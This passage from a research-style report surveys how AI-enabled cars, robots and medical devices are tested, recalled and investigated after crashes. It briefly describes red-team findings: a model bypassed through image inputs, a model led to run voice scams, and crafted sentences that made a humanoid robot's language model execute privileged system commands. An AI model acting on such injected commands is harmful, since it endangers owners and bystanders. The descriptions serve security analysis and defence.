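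ETSI, a European standards body, wrote a standard specifically for AI, EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* covered its release in January 2026. The 13 principles in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cover the stages of a system's life, with four on design, five on development, one on deployment, two on maintenance and one on disposal. Some provisions address problems particular to AI, such as the requirement that developers record where public training data came from in case somebody has tampered with it. Others would suit any software, such as a published policy for outsiders who want to report a flaw.

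The ninth principle requires developers to test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment before they release it. ETSI recommends but does not require independent testers and a new round of security testing after a major update. It never mentions penetration testing by name, so a company could probably comply by having its own staff run tests that include no serious attempt to break in.

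| Document | Products | Security testing | Penetration testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles | Required | Not prescribed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Required | One of several methods |
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Industrial control products | Required | Required |
| FDA guidance | Medical devices | Recommended | Recommended |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most other connected products in the EU | Required | Not named |
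| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI models and systems | Required | Not named |

### Microsoft's tests of AI products

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's red team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, including both standalone models and applications built around a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not publish a count of the team's findings, so outsiders cannot work out how many concerned the model.

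The testers describe five cases, four of which concern a model's behaviour. One model usually refused dangerous requests in text but often complied when the same requests appeared in an image. Another complied when asked to persuade people to fall for a scam, and the testers connected it to speech software to show that it could do this aloud. They also examined how a chatbot answered people in distress and how an image generator depicted bosses and secretaries.

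The remaining case was an ordinary software flaw. A video application used an outdated component, and a malicious file could have given an attacker access to internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network, so any future flaw in it should do less harm.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their lessons, so the four-to-one ratio is not an estimate of how the findings divide overall. They also write that attacks on complete systems often work best in practice, and that simple techniques often do as well as mathematically optimised ones. Their evidence comes from software, so it gives little idea of what testers would find in a machine with motors and brakes.

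### The 2026 car-hacking contest

Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 drew 73 entries, which Childs calls a record. Over three days in January, the teams demonstrated 76 different zero-days, or flaws that had no fix yet, and won $1,047,000. They broke into chargers, infotainment systems and Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system for cars. The flaws were in ordinary software, file permissions and login details, and none involved a learned component.

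The contest favoured such flaws. Prizes in the Tesla category depended on where the entrant's code ended up running, so an altered road sign that fooled the cameras would presumably have earned nothing. According to VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Gears Up*, Tesla's Autopilot was an eligible target and a successful attack on it would have earned at least 20 points. The overall winners scored 28 in total, but the published results contain no attempt on Autopilot.

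Childs reports that the single published entry against Tesla combined two flaws to take over the infotainment system through a USB connection. Entrants worked on a bench-top unit rather than a car. Infotainment systems often connect to a vehicle's other computers, but the contest did not test whether this attack could reach the brakes.

Attacks that chained several flaws were common here too. Childs describes one attack on a charger that used six. Several teams went on to manipulate the signals that a charger sends to a car, which is closer to a physical effect than controlling a screen.

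### Tests of commercial robots

Besides the lawnmower and the window cleaner, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk. The lead researchers work for the security company Alias Robotics and used its AI agent, which started with only each product's name and worked under human supervision. They report 38 findings, with 9 on the lawnmower, 12 on the exoskeleton and 17 on the window cleaner. Two findings concerned data-protection law, the other 36 concerned ordinary software, networks, access and credentials, and none concerned a learned component.

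The total is somewhat inflated. Two of the lawnmower entries largely describe the same unencrypted connection, and two of the exoskeleton entries come only from reading its code. One of the window cleaner entries is inferred from the chip maker's default settings, and another problem appeared only once. But several of the confirmed findings are serious. The window cleaner accepted motor commands from any Bluetooth device in range, so a stranger up to about 70 metres away might be able to switch off the suction that holds it to the glass.

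The agent needed about seven hours for all three robots, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts, but its makers did not measure these times under controlled conditions. For the exoskeleton, an independent human team obtained similar results in about five hours. That time is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that such findings would previously have taken months, although the agent may still be much faster than human experts.

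The G1 gives testers more AI to attack, because it uses a language model to turn speech into actions. In December 2025, researchers including Shipei Qu of the security company Darknavy presented four weaknesses in the robot, which heise online's *39C3* describes. Three did not involve the model: the radio remote control used no encryption, the serial number often revealed the remote-access password, and the researchers could remove the software limits on the robot's movements. For the fourth, they used carefully chosen sentences to get the model to run system commands with full privileges. Training the model to refuse would help, but the robot's software also gave it far more system access than a conversation requires.

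Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1, both of which depended on ordinary flaws. One exploited a flaw in how the robot's chatbot service stored uploaded files, which did not involve the language model. The earlier study by Mayoral-Vilches mainly found encryption keys that never change and a steady flow of sound, images and other data to outside servers without the owner's explicit consent.

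| Test | Findings | About a model | About anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's AI products | 5 published cases | 4 | 1 |
| Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 | 76 flaws | 0 | 76 |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, three consumer robots | 38 findings | 0 | 38 |
| Qu and colleagues, Unitree G1 | 4 weaknesses | 1 | 3 |
| Laflamme, Unitree G1 | 2 attack routes | 0 | 2 |

These counts depend heavily on where the testers looked. Microsoft's team set out to examine models, but most of the others were looking for ways into a computer, and some of their targets may not have contained a learned component. *Not an Accident* (2026) notes that published flaws in humanoid robots mostly involve Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, internal messaging and data collection, while the algorithms that keep such robots from hurting people have received little attention. The table therefore can't show that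 models are more secure than the software around them.

Laflamme's test of the G1 shows that an attacker may not need to fool the model. According to Laflamme, somebody with full control of a G1 could replace its AI models or switch off its collision detection. Laflamme demonstrated full control but did not replace the models or switch off collision detection. Adversarial training would not protect a detector that an intruder can replace.

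### Finding flaws faster than makers fix them

AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, as the seven-hour test of three robots suggests, and it can also make known flaws cheaper to exploit. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced working attacks on published flaws for an average of $2.77 each. At that price, every product whose maker has not yet repaired a published flaw is at risk.

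Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that AI could produce reports of flaws faster than the people who process them can handle. They report that in 2024, 93.4 percent of the flaws newly submitted to the US National Vulnerability Database went unanalysed for months.

Repairs also take time, especially when the flaw is inside a physical product. Unitree corrected the ownership check on its servers within about two months of Laflamme's report, which protected every robot at once. The Bluetooth errors are in the robot's own firmware, and in late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not identify a version that fixed them. The server repair breaks Laflamme's chain, but anyone who finds another way to get the key could still exploit those errors. Unitree told the researchers that only the next generation of hardware would fix the unencrypted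 remote control.

The maker also has to be willing to accept vulnerability reports. Hypershell, the exoskeleton's maker, replied that it was not accepting them. Mayoral-Vilches complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that Unitree had ignored earlier warnings, although the company said in September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes for a newly published flaw. Companies can improve, and a year later Laflamme described working with Unitree as close to ideal.

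Manufacturers cannot always release a fix immediately, even when they want to, because engineers must first check that it does not interfere with a safety function. Tesla's October 2021 firmware update, for example, caused unwanted braking.

CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, also omits some flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for their 38 findings because they think CVE does little to get products repaired. A scanner that relies on the catalogue will therefore not recognise these flaws.

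Manufacturers can use the same AI tools before they release a product, when flaws cost much less to fix. They could have found the shared passwords and open service ports as easily as the agent did, within hours.

### When a test finds nothing

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that these testers did not find a way in within their scope and time. The formula for a detector's failure rate after a run of clean trials does not apply here, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

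What a penetration test finds depends heavily on how long it lasts, and also on the testers' skills. Laflamme's chain took three months to develop, and a two-week test of the same robot might well have missed it. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers published at least four separate investigations of Unitree's robots, and each found new weaknesses. A maker that had stopped after any one of them would have misjudged which weaknesses remained.

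According to the daily reports by Childs, 14 of the 16 attempts on one Alpine infotainment system at the contest succeeded. Ten of those successes came in the first two days, but on the third day three teams still used flaws that nobody had shown before.

A clean result also becomes less informative over time. An update may add a flaw, and attackers' tools improve even if the product stays the same. A car that withstood skilled testers in 2024 may not withstand an AI agent in 2026, and it could remain on the road for another ten years.

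Makers can get a rough idea of how much testers have missed by hiring two teams and comparing their findings. If the teams work independently and find n₁ and n₂ flaws, with m in common, the total number is about

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, including 4 that the first team also found. The second team has found 40 percent of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40 percent of all flaws, its 8 imply a total of about 20. Together the teams have found 14, so about 6 remain undiscovered.

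The real number is probably higher, because some flaws are much easier to find than others and both teams will tend to find those. Such overlap was common at the contest, where 30 of the 64 successful attempts that Childs lists involved at least one flaw that another team had already used or that was already known. The estimate also covers only the kinds of flaws that both teams know how to look for. For example, two teams of network specialists could report identical findings without knowing whether a sticker would keep the car from detecting a stop sign.

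## Records of products in service

People use a product in far more situations than testers can try, and some of the resulting failures end up in records. What people can learn from those records depends on who has to report what and whether anyone also counts the times when nothing went wrong.

### What gets recorded

| Record | Who produces it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The maker or operator, often because the law requires it | Events below the reporting threshold |
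| Recall | The maker, sometimes under pressure from a regulator | Defects corrected in an ordinary software update |
| Complaint | A user or bystander | Errors that nobody notices, such as an overlooked tumour |
| Telemetry (data the product sends to its maker) | The product | Objects the product never detected |
| Crash rate | Researchers who have both crash counts and mileage | Fleets whose operators do not publish mileage |

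A change in reporting rules can alter the number of reported crashes even when safety stays the same. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. At first, the order covered any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes one reported "crash" in which a car scraped its underside as it turned into a car park. In June 2025 the agency moved the threshold closer to the one for police reports, so a fall in reports after that date does not show that the cars became safer. By contrast, human drivers leave over half of their crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries.

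Operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read these descriptions and decide which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving vehicle hit the other, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7, which Jang attributes to the operators' wording. Towing is also a misleading sign of damage, because operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even after light damage. Only the self-driving vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other party needed one in 159.

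The most common gap in these records is how much the product was used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes by driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, and 41 by cars from its competitor Cruise. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Cruise's mileage is not public. Its rate would be 0.8 if its cars had driven as far as Waymo's, but 8.2 if they had driven 5 million miles.

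Cars with partial automation, which a driver must supervise, are even harder to study. The US National Transportation Safety Board explains in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* that inconsistent data recording limits what researchers can learn about these cars from the federal database.

### Recalls of medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls, which affected 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). Seventy-nine of the recalls (43.4 percent) began within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route.

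That percentage counts every recall, so a device with several is counted more than once. It is also biased toward early recalls, because a device cleared in 2023 had not yet had time for a late one. In the team's survival analysis, which allows for both problems, an estimated 3.4 percent of devices have a recall within one year and 8.2 percent within five, so about 40 percent of the five-year risk still falls in the first year.

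Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which the team suggests may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. But large companies probably sell more units and have more staff looking for problems, and either would lead to more recalls even if their devices were equally safe. Counts of units in use would help separate these explanations.

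In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Recall rates differed most between standalone software (14 of 664 devices, or 2.1 percent) and software combined with hardware (29 of 239, or 12.1 percent). After adjustment for other characteristics, the combined products had about 4.5 times the hazard of recall of standalone software (95 percent credible interval 1.9 to 10.7).

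This fits the view that much of the risk lies outside the model. However, a maker may recall a scanner that contains AI for a fault unrelated to the AI, such as a cracked cable. Makers of standalone software can also fix a mistake through a routine update that nobody labels a recall.

Neither study can isolate the model's share. Lee and colleagues' largest category, with 109 of the 182 recalls, is diagnostic or measurement errors, and a wrong measurement can come from a model, a worn sensor or a mix-up between patients. Ren and colleagues used international problem codes, which allow a rough sorting:

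| Part of the product | Problems reported (number of recalled devices) |
|---|---|
| Model or other software | Software operation (11), output (10) |
| Hardware | Mechanical (4), electrical (3), manufacturing or packaging (3), material (2) |
| Integration | Communication (5), compatibility (3), connection (1) |
| Operations | Usage (12), human–device interface (4) |

One device can appear in several rows. Ren and colleagues conclude that usage problems most often triggered recalls, but the codes come from incident reports and safety notices about each device, and the recall may have had a different cause. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the team found no matching report or notice, so anyone watching only those two sources would have had no warning of the recall.

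### Recalls of driverless cars

Records of driverless-car recalls cover fewer cases but give more detail. Waymo announced at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The first, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles such as buses. This caused no known problems at stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

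Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September. The company began releasing a correction on 5 November and knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Outsiders also kept records. NHTSA opened its investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo.

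Flooded roads led to the next recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A better water detector would not have helped, because the car had already detected the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered construction zones on freeways, including seven in the San Francisco area on a single day. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones "and/or" given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Ads software may cause unexpected vehicle movement* (2026) reports that another company, Avride, recalled cars that could change lanes without leaving enough room.

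| Recall | Vehicles | Where the problem arose |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | Integration: new predictions triggered an old rule |
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | After detection, in the decision to continue |
| Waymo, construction zones | 3,871 | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Avride, lane changes | 223 | Not stated |

This sorting relies on the companies' descriptions of the defects. The form's separate field for the cause is blank in all three Waymo reports. NHTSA (2026) filed the construction-zone recall under self-driving "software", a label that would fit either a badly trained network or a badly written rule. Waymo did not state which of the functions involved are learned, although prediction probably is.

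Even engineers with full access can find it hard to separate the causes of a failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robot systems, which found that failures often spread across several components even when the repair changed a single file. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that different causes can produce the same behaviour, and that current tools look for the one most likely cause.

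### A better model with an old threshold

The school-bus problem arose because one part changed without a change to the part that used its output. The same can happen when a model improves. Suppose an emergency brake acts when its detector's confidence score exceeds 0.8, a threshold engineers chose for the old model. A new model separates people from posts more accurately, but its training method makes its scores less extreme. The developers compare the two models on 1,000 pedestrians and 1,000 posts, using a benchmark that counts any score above 0.5 as a detection.

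| Model and braking threshold | Benchmark accuracy | Pedestrians missed by the brake | Needless braking for posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, 0.8 | 95% | 40 | 10 |
| New model, 0.8 | 98% | 100 | 2 |
| New model, 0.7 | 98% | 30 | 8 |

In these invented figures, the new model makes 40 errors on the benchmark instead of 100. But in the car it misses two and a half times as many pedestrians, because 90 of them score between 0.5 and 0.8, which counts as a detection on the benchmark but does not make the car brake. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 makes the product better than before on both measures. The developers would have found the problem by testing the new model at the car's threshold, and they should repeat that test for every rule that depends on the score.

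### Crash rates of driverless cars

Teoh and two colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, identified 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024. They removed those that were not crashes, were not on a public road or happened under manual control. All three then read the descriptions of the remaining crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They compared the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that passed this test with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

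Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but this is based on only two crashes. Waymo drove mostly in Phoenix and San Francisco, so its miles were split among the cities differently from those of human drivers. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the overall reduction to about 67 percent.

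Other differences between the Waymo and human crash data are harder to correct for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes, and nobody has published mileage by speed limit. Arizona requires police reports for damage above $300, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000. This may inflate the human crash rate in Phoenix, where Waymo's advantage was largest. The analysis is independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage data and wrote the crash descriptions.

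Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang estimates that empty vehicles account for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash hurts somebody.

Waymo's own researchers and insurers have also found large reductions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. These were liability claims, which arise mainly when the insured car is at fault, so they should fall further than crashes overall.

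Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data and so allows every operator to be included. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two were equally common. The mix of crash types can't show which group crashes more often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type as human drivers would have the same mix.

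### Road data and tests

The IIHS result provides evidence that testing before release cannot, because it covers 50 million miles of real traffic, including combinations of events that no test designer would have thought of. The absence of deaths over that distance is only weak evidence that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes, with about a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, so later studies will be able to estimate its rate more precisely.

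Crash rates also describe only past driving. The 50 million miles include many software versions, but not the release that caused the school-bus violations, and they include no freeway driving. Engineers also can't use crash rates to tell quickly that a new release is worse. At its 2024 mileage, Waymo could expect about four police-reportable crashes a month. If a release doubled that to eight, engineers could not be sure after one month that the release was worse, because even at the old rate, a month with eight or more crashes would occur by chance roughly once every year and a half.

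Engineers can run the old and new software through the same test scene a thousand times, so any difference in the results comes from the software. They can also put a mannequin in front of the car, remove a sensor signal or flood a test track without endangering anybody. They need to run these tests before release, because a dangerous fault produces service data only while people are exposed to it.

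### Keeping a released product safe

Crashes are too rare to guide weekly decisions, so engineers track more frequent events. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a limit that, if crossed, shows the claim is false. If the case assumes that a car's blockage check misses at most 1 dirty lens in 20, garages can test this by recording the state of the lens at every service and comparing it with the car's log. A runtime monitor can provide data as well as protection. For example, the car can save a recording whenever radar follows a moving object for two seconds and the camera's detector never reports it. Staff can then examine misses that the detector could not log itself.

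Indicators can also reveal drift, in which the world moves away from the training data. Electric scooters become popular, or a supplier changes the coating on a lens. A common way to detect drift is to sort inputs into groups and compare each group's share in training, bᵢ, with its share now, aᵢ. The population stability index is

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / bᵢ),

and many analysts treat values below 0.1 as unimportant. Suppose scooter riders rise from 1 to 5 percent of the people a car meets. The index is then about 0.07, which raises no alarm. But if the detector misses half of scooter riders and 0.1 percent of everyone else, its overall miss rate has risen from 0.6 to 2.6 percent. The measured index would probably be lower still, because the car can't count the riders it misses. Engineers therefore also need people to label a regular sample of recent recordings, with extra examples from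 groups on which the model is weak.

When a maker changes the software, it can limit the damage from a mistake by updating a few vehicles first. Suppose a fleet meets 500 stopped school buses a day, a faulty release wrongly passes one in 100, and engineers need ten days to correct it. In that time there will be about 50 violations if every car has the release, but only two or three if 5 percent of the fleet has it. However, the smaller group meets only 25 buses a day, so it needs 12 days for a 95 percent chance of at least one violation. A maker that moves to the next stage after a week without violations may not have waited long enough.

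Rolling back to the previous version is often the fastest remedy, but it also removes the new version's other improvements, including security fixes, and it works only if the older software can still read current maps and data. Waymo instead wrote a fix for the school-bus fault and released it in stages over 12 days. It had no software remedy ready for flooded roads, so on the day of the incident it used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow the operational design domain. The construction-zone remedy combined new software with more help from remote staff.

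After that remedy, Waymo cars again entered construction zones, and California barred the company from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Permission to change a learned component

Regulators that approve a product before sale must decide which later changes need a new approval. The FDA can approve changes to a medical device's model in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The plan describes the intended changes, such as retraining a tumour detector on images from a new scanner, and how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. It also includes an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. Each update must follow the plan and leave the device's intended use unchanged.

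The protection this gives depends on the tests in the plan. The new pedestrian detector in the example above would have passed if the plan had required only higher benchmark accuracy, but it would have failed a test of the whole device at its working threshold.

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for road vehicles in the European Union and other places that apply it. In the EU, it has covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. An authority first audits the manufacturer's system for managing updates, and the resulting certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must identify the compatible vehicles, work out which other systems depend on the changed one, and assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the existing approval or a new one. If an update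 fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

The regulation applies to all software that matters for approval and has no special test for learned components. Its requirement to trace dependencies is the most relevant to them, since a similar check might have caught Waymo's conflict between new predictions and an old rule. But tracing a dependency shows only that one part uses another's output, so engineers still have to test how the two behave together.

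American car makers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually examines an update only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 it began to investigate whether Waymo's school-bus correction had worked. Most of the school-bus violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. But the corrected software had been on the road for a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months. To tell whether the correction reduced the rate of violations, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

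## Accident investigations

Crash rates can show that one fleet crashes less often than another, but not why a particular car hit a particular person. To find that out, investigators put sensor logs, video, phone records and interviews on a single timeline. At each point they can ask what would have changed the outcome. For a product with a learned component, that includes whether a better model would have prevented the harm.

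### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90, and employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

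| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | 45 | A bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
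| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Emergency, but no braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Warning sound and gradual slowing |

The software detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian, so a better classifier might have saved her. The wrong labels mattered so much because the rest of the software used them to predict how she would move. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started a new prediction. It treated unknown objects as stationary and expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. Together, her positions over those four seconds would have shown something crossing the road at walking pace, whatever its label.

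Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In the company's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation tested all the changes at once, so it can't show which were necessary.

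The car was still about 22 metres from impact when the software registered an imminent collision. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they made the car wait for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no warning during that second. If, after the wait, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. The design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe.

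The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, changes that don't involve the model would have reduced this speed. Removing the delay but keeping Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have reduced it to between 30 and 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have been a little over 20 mph. With all the braking the road surface allowed, and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have been about 14 mph.

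The Volvo's own emergency brake might have prevented the collision, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The brake prevented a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. It might have performed worse in the actual crash, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the NTSB says the pedestrian function worked. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system takes priority, so the two systems can now run together.

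The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. In a later test on the same road at night, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. In autumn 2017, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which let it run more test cars. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the videos. It had no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

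The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The same facts support putting more weight on the company. People who supervise automation tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, yet Uber still relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency.

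### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the firms' reports into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

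A woman stepped into a crosswalk after the lights had turned green for traffic. The learned prediction software in a Cruise self-driving car calculated that she would be out of the way in time, so the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane. Oncoming traffic then blocked her in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her. The Cruise software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

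The impact sent her into the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. According to Exponent, the car could still have avoided her by braking immediately. At 18.4 mph it needed under 4 metres to stop on a dry road, which left about a third of a second for the brakes to respond. But the software had largely lost track of her and did not command braking until half a second later, when it detected something in the road. The car hit her at 18.6 mph. Better tracking and prediction would probably have prevented this second impact, though not the Nissan's.

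The car ran over her, stopped, and set off again a twentieth of a second later. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was pulling the car over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. An error about the car's position on its map contributed to the decision to move. The car's body blocked the lidar's view of the area close to it, but a camera on the left recorded the woman's legs throughout. The car reached 7.7 mph before wheel slip triggered a separate protective response that stopped it. Without that response, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

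A better detector might have recognised the pedestrian's legs. Even with the same detector, the car would not have dragged her if it had been required to stay still after a collision until a person had looked at the scene. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman recommends this rule and suggests that Cruise may have avoided it because people had criticised its cars for blocking streets. An engineer using STPA before release could have found the same rule by asking when the command to pull over would be dangerous.

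Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was largely a SOTIF problem.

Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had seen the woman on the car's bonnet and heard the bumps. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander did. Cruise classed the event as a minor collision for about the first two hours. By the time it met regulators the next day, more than 100 people at the company knew about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says Cruise did not disclose it, and the company's first report to NHTSA left it out.

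California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. The company recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). No improvement to the model would have prevented Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging, and Koopman thinks that failure did more than the crash itself to shut the company down.

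Cruise commissioned both reports while it was trying to regain its permits. Parts of Exponent's report are redacted, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. Koopman therefore advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. This makes the damaging details, such as the car's acceleration towards a person in a crosswalk, more credible.

### A school bus in Austin, 2026

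Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 addressed a fault in which a new prediction method triggered an old rule against blocking buses. According to NHTSA, the correction gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way, and every affected car had it by 17 November 2025. But on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin after a different sequence of events.

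According to preliminary facts in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

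The car stopped, as it should have, but a human agent then gave the wrong answer when asked whether the signals were active. That one answer was apparently enough to let the car proceed. A detector that could determine that the signals were active might have made the question unnecessary. A second check could also have caught the mistake, such as a rule to stay stopped for as long as the cameras detect an extended stop arm. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered as they did.

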